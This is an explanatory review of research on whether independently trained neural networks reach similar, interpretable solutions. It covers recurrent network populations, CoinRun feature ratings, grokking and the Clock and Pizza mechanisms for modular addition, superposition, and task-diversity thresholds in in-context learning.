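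Each extra unit in the student has 21 weights. It added 10.8 necessary combinations while the student was narrower than the teacher, but only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width. The wider students are therefore unlikely to be minimal, and the m/d bound guarantees little about them. Their task requires no more units than the teacher has, so the bound guarantees at most 25% for a student four times as wide as its teacher.

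Matveev and colleagues tested three standard ways of deleting weights or whole units, which could expose a small, readable network if the redundancy sat in particular units. With all three, they had to keep more weights as the students grew. They conclude that the redundancy is instead spread over combinations of many weights. They did not retrain the networks after deleting parts of them, which might have allowed them to delete more.

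In networks that classify handwritten digits, the number of necessary combinations kept rising roughly in proportion to network size, although accuracy hardly changed. The number of combinations remained a small fraction of the number of weights. The levelling-off in the imitation task may therefore not be typical, and networks may use additional units in some way even on a simple real task.

### Tests on populations of recurrent networks

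The most thorough test of the contravariance principle is the study of 3,400 recurrent networks by Huang and colleagues. They used four tasks:

| Task | What the network has to do | How the researchers made it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each channel | More channels, from 3 to 32 |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was stronger | More channels, a longer delay or a second output |
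| Sine wave | Produce a wave of a given frequency | More channels |
| Path integration | Track a position from speed and direction | Three dimensions instead of two |

For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks with 128 units from different random weights. They stopped training soon after a network reached an error threshold, which was the same for the easy and hard versions of a task. This makes it unlikely that half-learned solutions explain the differences. They then measured solution degeneracy, or how much the networks differed from one another, at three levels:

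- For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences or delays twice as long as those in training, and calculated how much the size of the error varied among the 50 networks.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next activity from its recent activity, and compared these rules after rotating them to fit each other as well as possible.
- For weights, they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weights.

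They also varied three other factors. The table shows how each one affected the similarity between networks:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex or numerous connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

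The result for dynamics held for all four tasks, for each way of making delayed discrimination harder, and when the networks had to predict a chaotic system with 16 to 32 variables. Differences between networks were on average about ten times as large as those between two samples of activity from the same network, so they were not just measurement noise.

However, similar dynamics do not imply matching units, because the comparison allows any rotation, so it is closer to a test of weak alignment than of strong alignment. Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' representations while ignoring their order in time, and difficulty did not have the same consistent effect. A linear probe also ignores order in time, so networks with similar dynamics could still give different probe results.

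The behavioural result needs a similar qualification, because networks with equally large errors count as consistent even if they make different mistakes or all fail badly.

Huang and colleagues suggest that solutions to harder tasks have weights that are further apart, and that training has to move the weights further from their starting values to reach these solutions. But their measure of distance also grows with the size of the weights, because doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them. Part of the increase in distance may therefore occur only because harder tasks lead to larger weights.

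Reordering the units also doesn't remove some differences that have no effect on the output. These networks use tanh, so reversing the sign of a unit's activity, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts the combination of similar dynamics and different weights, because many sets of weights can carry out the same computation. That is reasonable, but nobody matched single units in this experiment, so it does not test their strongest claim.

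Feature learning may also explain the effect on dynamics. A network can solve an easy task mostly with the random features it starts with, while a harder task forces it to build new ones. Huang and colleagues confirmed that harder tasks changed the networks more. Strengthening feature learning without changing the task also made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. Difficulty may therefore work partly by changing how networks learn, even if the number of possible solutions stays the same. This cannot be the whole explanation, because stronger feature learning made behaviour on longer sequences less consistent, whereas harder tasks made it more consistent. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning causes networks to overfit the training task.

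Widening a layer lowers the share of matching units that the m/d bound guarantees, but wider networks were more alike at every level when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Something other than a tight fit between task and network can therefore make solutions similar.

### Networks that collapse to one solution on simple tasks

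Networks trained on easy tasks often vary less than we would expect if such tasks have many solutions. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to add up the numbers in whichever of two noisy streams a cue selected. The networks started from different random weights of four sizes, and all of them found the same solution. For each cue, the network's activity can rest in a row of states, and its position along the row stores the running total.

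The researchers then trained another network on the same task, penalizing it if its activity could linearly predict the first network's activity. This network also learned the task, but it used oscillating activity and did not store the total in resting states. The same method produced networks that could remember three flip-flop channels without resting states. Some of these alternative solutions did better than the standard ones on difficult or unfamiliar versions of their tasks.

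The tasks had several quite different solutions, but ordinary training kept finding the same one because of its inductive bias. Without the penalty, an observer could easily have concluded that each task had only one solution.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, made the same point with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A network without non-linear functions receives a number and has to return it after a delay τ. If W contains its recurrent weights, b its input weights and c its output weights, it solves the task whenever

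c · e^((W − I)τ) · b = 1

where I is the identity matrix. With 100 units, this is one equation for 10,200 weights, so the set of solutions is enormous. Yet training from small initial weights leads to a particularly simple solution, in which the input, the memory and the output all use a single direction of activity. Activity in that direction fades slowly enough for the network to read the number out at the end.

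Other solutions are much more complicated. Qian and Pehlevan looked for networks with as little total activity as possible and found ones that pass the signal through many directions in turn and amplify it shortly before the output. These networks solve the same task, so the task's difficulty cannot explain why ordinary training leads to the simple solution.

However, networks trained on simple tasks do not always converge on one solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained networks with only two units to move from one given state to another by a fixed time. Some settled near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it once and then faded to zero. The researchers also trained 400 larger networks on each of three timing and comparison tasks, and found a handful of distinct types of solution for each.

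In one of those tasks, the network receives two pulses, then has to wait as long as the interval between them before responding. Some networks time both intervals with the same sequence of internal states. If the second pulse comes much later than in training, these networks respond before it arrives. Others use a separate sequence for each interval and do not make this mistake. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task, although one part of the mechanism was largely the same in every run.

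Huang and colleagues found that networks were less alike on the easy version of a task than on the hard version, but networks can vary more on the easy version and still share one basic type of solution. In the task with two streams, Qian and Pehlevan also found that the standard networks' dynamics differed slightly depending on the size of their initial weights, but the alternative solutions differed from all of them by far more. Huang and colleagues did not sort their networks into types, and they leave to future work how difficulty affects the choice between types. The answer may also depend on the measure, since features that are easy to compute can be more consistent between training runs than hard ones.

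### Why agreement is not interpretability

Suppose two networks both learn "y = x1" from the lopsided XOR data. They agree perfectly, but neither has learned the process that generated the data. The alignment theorems do not rule this out, because they compare networks only with each other. Even with strong alignment, matched units may respond to the same mixture of hidden variables, such as size and brightness.

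Agreement between networks does not make their mechanism readable either. The conventionally trained network that draws a skull has split and mixed-up concepts. If we copy it and shuffle the units within each layer of the copy, the two networks are strongly aligned throughout, but the copy is just as hard to understand. If a hard task forced every network into this form, researchers would measure complete agreement and still have no useful description of the mechanism.

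Cao and Yamins accept that a trained network may have no short formula or clear division into parts. They propose a different kind of understanding, which explains the network's form by the demands that shaped it, much as biologists explain similar fins in unrelated animals by the demands of swimming. This can be a good explanation, but it does not let anyone predict the network's answer to a particular input.

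In the studies of recurrent networks, the easiest mechanisms to interpret were the rows of resting states and the single direction of memory, which both came from ordinary training on simple tasks. The alternative network for the two streams was harder to interpret, and linear methods often gave inconsistent estimates of the stream it had to ignore. The low-activity memory networks were even more misleading, because their largest activity patterns were not the ones that most influenced the output.

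## Experiments that vary the amount of training data: a video game and modular addition

Two networks can match unit for unit and still be unreadable, so researchers studying what makes networks readable have to measure readability itself. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study led by Jacob Hilton, measured it in networks that play the video game CoinRun. The researchers varied the number of different levels used in training but kept the game and the typical difficulty of a level the same.

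### Features in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding saws, enemies and lava, and tries to reach a coin at the end. A program generates the levels at random, so the supply is almost unlimited. The researchers trained convolutional networks by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward. At each step, a network receives a 64 × 64 pixel image and outputs a probability for each possible action and an estimate of its chance of reaching the coin.

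To find features, the researchers calculated how much each part of the activity in one middle layer raised or lowered this estimate. They summarised the results as a few recurring patterns and highlighted where in the picture each one appeared. In a network trained on unlimited levels, the patterns matched objects such as coins, saws and enemies.

They also tested whether the network used these features. When they edited the weights to remove the saw feature, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they instead left the weights unedited and made the saws invisible, the network lost 32.2% of levels to them. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect saws, which the researchers had not found.

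By contrast, a network trained on only 100 levels had features that focused on irrelevant background objects, and its estimate of success rose smoothly during a level. The smooth rise suggests that the network had memorised how much of each level remained.

The researchers then trained two networks for each of seven numbers of levels. Two of them independently rated 8 features per network, based on whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table shows averages calculated from their published figures:

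| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

Success on the training levels stayed above 99% throughout, so it did not reflect these differences. Success on new levels matched them more closely, but not perfectly. It rose by 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 training levels, while the ratings did not improve. With 3,000 training levels, the networks completed 90% of new levels, but the raters could make sense of only about a third of their features.

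### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers proposed that a network usually develops interpretable features for one level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the only layer with clearly interpretable features was the one that detects objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to contain memorised combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

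The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret only fairly general features, and nothing in training pushes a network to develop them when special cases are enough. The researchers did not expect the "if" part to hold strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

An unsuccessful experiment supports this qualification. The researchers tried to generate pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit, a method that works well on networks trained on photographs. For CoinRun, it produced only clouds of colour. They retrained the network with randomly generated designs for the objects, and separately with noise added to the images, but the pictures did not improve. They attribute this to how little visual ability CoinRun requires, even with these changes. A network can recognise a saw from a small group of pixels. This shortcut works on the game's images but not on the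 much wider range of images that the method searches. The added variety did not make such shortcuts fail, so training did not discourage them.

The ratings themselves have several weaknesses:

- At 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of a network's features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75% of the same features that way.
- The researchers did not see the number of levels, but they could guess it from how smoothly the estimate of success rose.
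- They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it.

The criteria also favoured networks that use the right objects. A network that tracks its progress using the background scenery would get a low rating, even if a person could describe this shortcut and predict the network's mistakes.

The lowest rating at 100,000 levels was above the highest at 100, so the trend is still too large to dismiss. But it comes from 14 networks and one game, and the researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

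Later studies have confirmed only the finding about performance on new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained networks on 16 games, including CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The networks sometimes had to train on 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a similar effect in games with several players. Neither study measured interpretability, and the CoinRun ratings appear to have no published replication.

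### Two ways to fill in an addition table

Modular addition allows a more precise comparison, because researchers know what a correct mechanism could look like. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such operations, mostly with p = 97. They represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 3 comes after 2. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

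A network can memorise the answers it sees, which doesn't help with the missing entries. It can also place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this second mechanism in transformers trained on modular addition:

1. Represent a number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle.
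2. Combine the points for a and b to get the point for their sum:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

   sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c). The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the correct answer then scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers. With p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.994. If the network adds the scores from a second frequency, k = 17, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.73, which increases the margin from 0.006 to 0.27. Trained networks typically use several frequencies.

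This mechanism is interpretable, and it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs missing from training. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by removing individual frequencies from the network.

### Why the rule can arrive late

Power and colleagues found that a network could memorise its training examples long before it learned the rest of the table. In their best-known example, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It became almost perfect on the training examples in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

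The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In one experiment, networks learned a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less increased the time they took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen entries by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make training about five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more closely together.

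Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between a memorising circuit and a circuit that follows the rule. Their networks used weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

Even when a network answers every training example correctly, it can reduce its prediction error by giving the correct answers higher scores. This usually requires larger weights, which increase the penalty. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces high scores with smaller weights.

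The memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while the rule needs the same weight however many examples there are. In a simplified example, suppose each stored answer takes 1 unit of weight and the rule takes 1,500. Memorising 1,000 examples then takes less weight than the rule, but memorising 2,000 takes more. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two need equal weight the critical dataset size.

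They tested separately how large the weights must be for memorisation and for the circle mechanism. Networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but networks that relied almost entirely on the circle mechanism did not.

If the rule is more efficient than memorisation, generalisation is delayed when the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. The memorising circuit produces most of the answers at first, then the rule circuit grows and gradually takes over. Nanda and colleagues observed inside networks that the circle mechanism was already growing stronger before the network removed the memorised answers, so the sudden rise in test accuracy came from a gradual internal change.

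The best evidence for a critical size comes from shrinking the training set after networks have learned the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on a whole table with p = 113, which has 12,769 entries, until they answered perfectly, then continued training them on only part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining entries fell almost to zero, even though the examples they trained on were all still correct. The drop occurred at about the same training-set size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts.

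They estimated the critical size at somewhat below 1,500 entries, or less than 12% of the table. Just above this size, the two circuits should be almost equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 entries, at least six reached intermediate accuracy on unseen entries, one of them 83%. These networks apparently combined the rule with memorised answers.

### Conditions other than the amount of data

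Grokking also happens without weight decay, as in the famous division example, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that training also tends to keep weights small, though less strongly than weight decay does. They also leave open why the rule is slower to learn.

Later work has shown how much the delay depends on the training settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of small mathematical tasks where it was first found. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks to report whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. With more, they memorised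 first and learned the rule later. With more still, they learned the rule without memorising first, and with too much, they learned nothing.

Two papers report that the delay does not always occur. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains networks on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, because networks trained on larger shares generalise without the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay to the difference in weight size between the memorising and rule-following solutions. In all 20 runs on modular multiplication, the networks memorised first and generalised later. On a task similar to the one with 0s and 1s, the final networks had larger weights than the memorising ones, and there was no delay.

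Late generalisation therefore shows only that the network found a way to memorise the training data first, not that it found a better rule.

More data does not always lead networks to learn the rule either. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Their networks memorised the training examples but did not generalise within the available training time, even when trained on 95% of the table. The table was no larger than the one for addition, so the cause must have been the operation.

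A regular pattern inside a network also doesn't prove that the network follows the rule. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise but then switched to memorising while its representation of the numbers stayed periodic. Someone who saw that periodic pattern in its weights might have wrongly concluded that the network had learned to add.

### The Clock and the Pizza

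Networks that learn the whole table from the same data may still use different mechanisms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much each token contributes to another. In the other, these contributions were fixed and equal.

They concluded that the ordinary transformer adds angles in the way described above, which they call the Clock. This requires multiplying numbers that come from a and b, and attention can do that. The other transformer used a method they call the Pizza, which starts from the point halfway between a and b:

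midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor gives a direction that depends only on a + b. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. In effect, it divides the disc into slices like a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

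The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and contains no information about their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

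Because of this difference, the networks made different mistakes when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each. The Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on this distance. When the researchers isolated each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

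The researchers gradually changed how much a transformer relied on attention and found a sharp transition between the two methods. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. The task and training examples stayed the same, so neither can explain why the networks learned different methods.

Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect test accuracy passed a strict test for circular representations. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. A network can therefore learn a simple rule perfectly and still be hard to interpret.

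### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a more general procedure, not different algorithms. Each hidden unit responds to a group of possible answers that are neighbours on its circle. For example, when p = 59 and the unit's frequency is 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours. Units with other frequencies form different groups, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to all the active groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and found this pattern in several architectures.

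In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined all units with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. In the first hidden layer, pairs of inputs formed a filled disc in both types of transformer, including two of the original networks from Zhong and colleagues. The Pizza would produce such a disc, whereas the Clock would place all pairs on a ring. The results were almost the same for both types across hundreds of newly trained networks.

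This is strong evidence that the first-layer representations are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the differences they measured in the networks' outputs remain. The number of algorithms depends partly on what a description has to predict. The general procedure explains why the undamaged networks answer correctly, but predicting which sums will fail after a network loses a circle requires more detail.

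The origin of the circles is less disputed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage that training strengthens.

### How much of the mathematics do networks capture?

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that follows a few simple rules. Among other things, a group must have an identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged. In modular addition, this is 0. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tested whether networks that learn a group's table also capture such general facts. They looked for three:

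| Fact | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order does not matter in addition | Does the network give a + b and b + a the same answer, even before it answers correctly? | Partly captured |
| The identity changes nothing | Does the network learn sums with 0 earlier than others, or apply the rule to a number it has never seen as an input? | No sign of it |
| Some elements form a smaller group (a subgroup) | Can a linear probe detect subgroups better than random sets of the same size? | Often, but not in every network |

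During training, the networks' outputs for a + b and b + a began to match sooner than their outputs for other pairs of sums with the same correct answer, so the first result is not simply a consequence of getting answers right. For numbers missing from the training inputs, agreement was above chance but still poor.

The failure with 0 is weaker evidence than it seems. A network that has never received a number as an input cannot have learned where that number belongs on a circle. A person can answer "7 + 0" at once partly because they know that the 7 in the question and the 7 in the answer are the same symbol. These networks are not given that information.

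The subgroup result varied even between networks with identical settings, some of which solved the task but had probe scores close to chance. For rearrangements of five objects, transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task showed signs of a particular subgroup, while those that learned it within 20–50 passes did not. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower, grokking-like training may lead to cleaner solutions. This is plausible, but the evidence is a trend they noticed among a few unstable training runs, and all the networks saw the same share of the table.

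### Storing data points or features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used an even simpler network, in which the difference between memorising and generalising is directly visible. Each input x is a list of 10,000 numbers, which are the true features. Any one of them is zero 99.9% of the time. The network compresses the list into two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

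h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Because h has only two numbers, the researchers could plot it on a page.

With a small training set, the network stored the data points themselves. The examples formed a regular polygon, with one corner for each example, while the features were scattered in no obvious order. With a large training set, the network learned features that also occur in new examples. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

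Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the error on new examples was higher than with less data. Adding data can therefore make a network perform worse and harder to interpret before it improves. The CoinRun ratings also fell slightly between 100 and 300 levels, but mostly because of one researcher's unusually high rating.

A memorising network can thus seem orderly to a researcher who knows to look for data points. Someone who looked only for features would have found the small-data networks confusing, and might have blamed the networks rather than their own focus on features.

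Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern. In Jermyn's version, the switch to features needed about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither side could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how often each feature appeared. Networks learned features once each had appeared about ten times, so features ten times as common needed about a tenth as many examples. The strength of weight decay had no noticeable effect on this threshold, and it also did not affect the critical size in modular addition. With more than two hidden units, the pattern was less clear.

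Jermyn's last experiment separated the number of examples from their variety. One example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000 examples, which was large enough for the network to learn features. The network stored this example in place of one of its five features. When more than five examples were repeated in this way, the network stored five of them and learned none of the features.

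## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks: learning from examples in the prompt

The networks that learned modular addition each had a single rule to find. Researchers can also train a transformer on thousands of related rules and vary the number of rules. They usually do this with in-context learning, where a network has to work out a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Networks trained on few tasks tend to recognise which of those tasks the examples come from, while networks trained on many can often solve new tasks too.

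### Inferring a hidden task

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear functions. A task is a list of eight numbers, w, and each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y) that follow the same task:

y = w·x + noise

Here x is a random list of eight numbers, w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs, without being given w.

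Before training, the researchers drew K tasks at random, sampling each entry of w from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these K tasks with new values of x and new noise, so no sequence repeated even though the tasks did.

There are two ideal ways to predict y, and both multiply the new x by an estimate of w, written ŵ. The memorising predictor has a list of the K training tasks and averages them, with more weight on those that fit the earlier pairs:

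ŵ = p₁·w₁ + … + p_K·w_K

pᵢ is proportional to exp( −[sum of (y − wᵢ·x)²] / 2σ² )

The weights pᵢ add up to 1. The general predictor has no such list and works for any task from the bell curve. It is a standard method called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is an earlier x, y is the list of earlier answers, and I is the identity matrix. When x is a single number, the formula becomes [sum of x·y] / [(sum of x²) + σ²].

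Suppose x is a single number and there are only two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. The table shows both estimates for a few prompts in which the noise happens to be zero.

| Earlier pairs (x, y) | True w | Memorising estimate | General estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, a training task | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1, a training task | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5, a new task | 0.96 | 0.40 |
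| (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | 0.5, a new task | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The memorising predictor is almost exactly right after one pair on the training task. On the new task, a second pair makes its estimate slightly worse, because the evidence rules out −1 and leaves only 1.

### Which process generated the data?

The memorising predictor is the correct model of the training data, because every sequence came from one of the K tasks. No other predictor has a lower average error on new sequences from those tasks. The general predictor correctly models how the researchers chose the K tasks, which was to draw them from a bell curve. With only two tasks, the training data contain almost no information about that bell curve.

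A memorising network has therefore recovered the generating process if we mean the choice among K tasks, but if we mean the bell curve, it has learned a shortcut that fails on new tasks.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object to the word "memorising" because the predictor stores the tasks rather than the training sequences, and it handles new sequences from those tasks well. They call it "specialised" instead.

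Bai and Huang (2026) give an example of memorising in the ordinary sense in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*. They derived an exact solution for the training of a simplified transformer with 110 weights, using one question per prompt. With 10 training prompts, the network fitted the answers almost perfectly while its error on new prompts rose. With 100, the error on new prompts fell throughout training. But each prompt had its own task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from more tasks or more data.

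### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues could vary the number of tasks, K, separately from the number of training sequences because they could reuse a task in any number of sequences. They first kept the total at 128 million sequences and varied K. Up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely matched the memorising predictor's, and the network did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its error moved towards that of ridge regression.

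They then kept K fixed and trained on two or four times as many sequences. More data about the same tasks should make them easier to memorise, and with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks the networks did become less like ridge regression. But with 32,768 tasks or more, the extra data made the networks more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the effect reverses, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the task-diversity threshold.

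The result is surprising because, just above the threshold, the memorising predictor still had a lower training error than ridge regression but was much worse on new tasks. In effect, the networks solved new tasks because they had not minimised their training error.

One possible explanation is that a network cannot store so many tasks precisely and stores a blurred list instead. To test this, the researchers replaced each task in the memorising predictor's list with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The trained networks still did better than this blurred predictor.

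The threshold was about 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. It rose roughly in proportion to the length of w, while the number of tasks needed to cover all possibilities rises exponentially with that length.

The threshold also depended on the network. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer wider or deeper raised it. Widening the larger transformer made no difference. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. A threshold such as 16,384 tasks therefore applies to one combination of task, network and training method.

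### How widely the tasks are spread

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how far apart the training tasks were, because even a large number of tasks offers little variety if they are nearly identical. Each task was a vector of ten numbers with length 1, which is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. All training tasks lay within an angle φ of one pole, while test tasks could lie anywhere on the sphere.

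When φ was below about 120°, the networks did well only on tasks from the training region. Above 120°, they did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy answers, the change came at about 135°.

An ideal predictor that assumes all tasks come from the training region can never produce an estimate outside that region. Here too, the networks generalised because they were not ideal predictors for their training data.

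A region of 120° already covers most of the sphere, though: 75% of the surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The networks did extrapolate to the rest, but they did not have to extrapolate far. Coverage alone cannot explain where the change occurs, because the change stayed near 120° when the researchers varied the number of dimensions. It also stayed there when they varied the network's depth.

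Goddard and colleagues also varied the spread and the number of tasks together, in 480 networks with 4 to 2,048 tasks each. They found three outcomes:

- With too few tasks, networks solved only the training tasks.
- With many tasks close together, they also solved new tasks from the same region.
- With many widely spread tasks, they solved tasks from the whole sphere.

In the second case, it is again unclear what would count as finding "the" generating process, because the network generalises beyond its list of training tasks but not beyond the region they came from. This specialisation helps when the prompt contains only a few pairs, where networks trained on a small region beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions.

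In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the error of a simplified transformer when training and test tasks vary along different directions. Additional training tasks reduce the error when the two sets are similar but can increase it when they are poorly aligned, apparently because the network adapts more closely to the training tasks. Their measure of alignment also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers.

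### The circuits on each side

These experiments compare outputs, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits that produce them. Their tasks were Markov chains, in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. With ten symbols, a task is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities. The network reads a sequence generated from one of K such tables and predicts the next symbol.

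To trace a circuit, the researchers replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that behaved like the general predictor used an induction head, which works in two steps:

1. The first attention layer gives each position a copy of the symbol before it.
2. The second attention layer finds the positions whose copied symbol matches the current symbol, and averages the symbols at those positions.

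For example, in the sequence A B A C A B A, the earlier As were followed by B, C and B. The circuit therefore estimates a probability of ⅔ for B and ⅓ for C, without needing any information about the training tasks.

Memorising networks used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task-recognition head. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to produce one list of numbers, called a task vector. The last part of the network uses the task vector and the current symbol to look up the next-symbol probabilities for that task.

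An intervention supports this description. When the researchers replaced the task vector from a sequence of task A with one from task B, the network predicted according to B's table, even though its prompt still came from A. Linear probes suggested that the task vector encoded how likely each training task was, rather than the statistics of the sequence.

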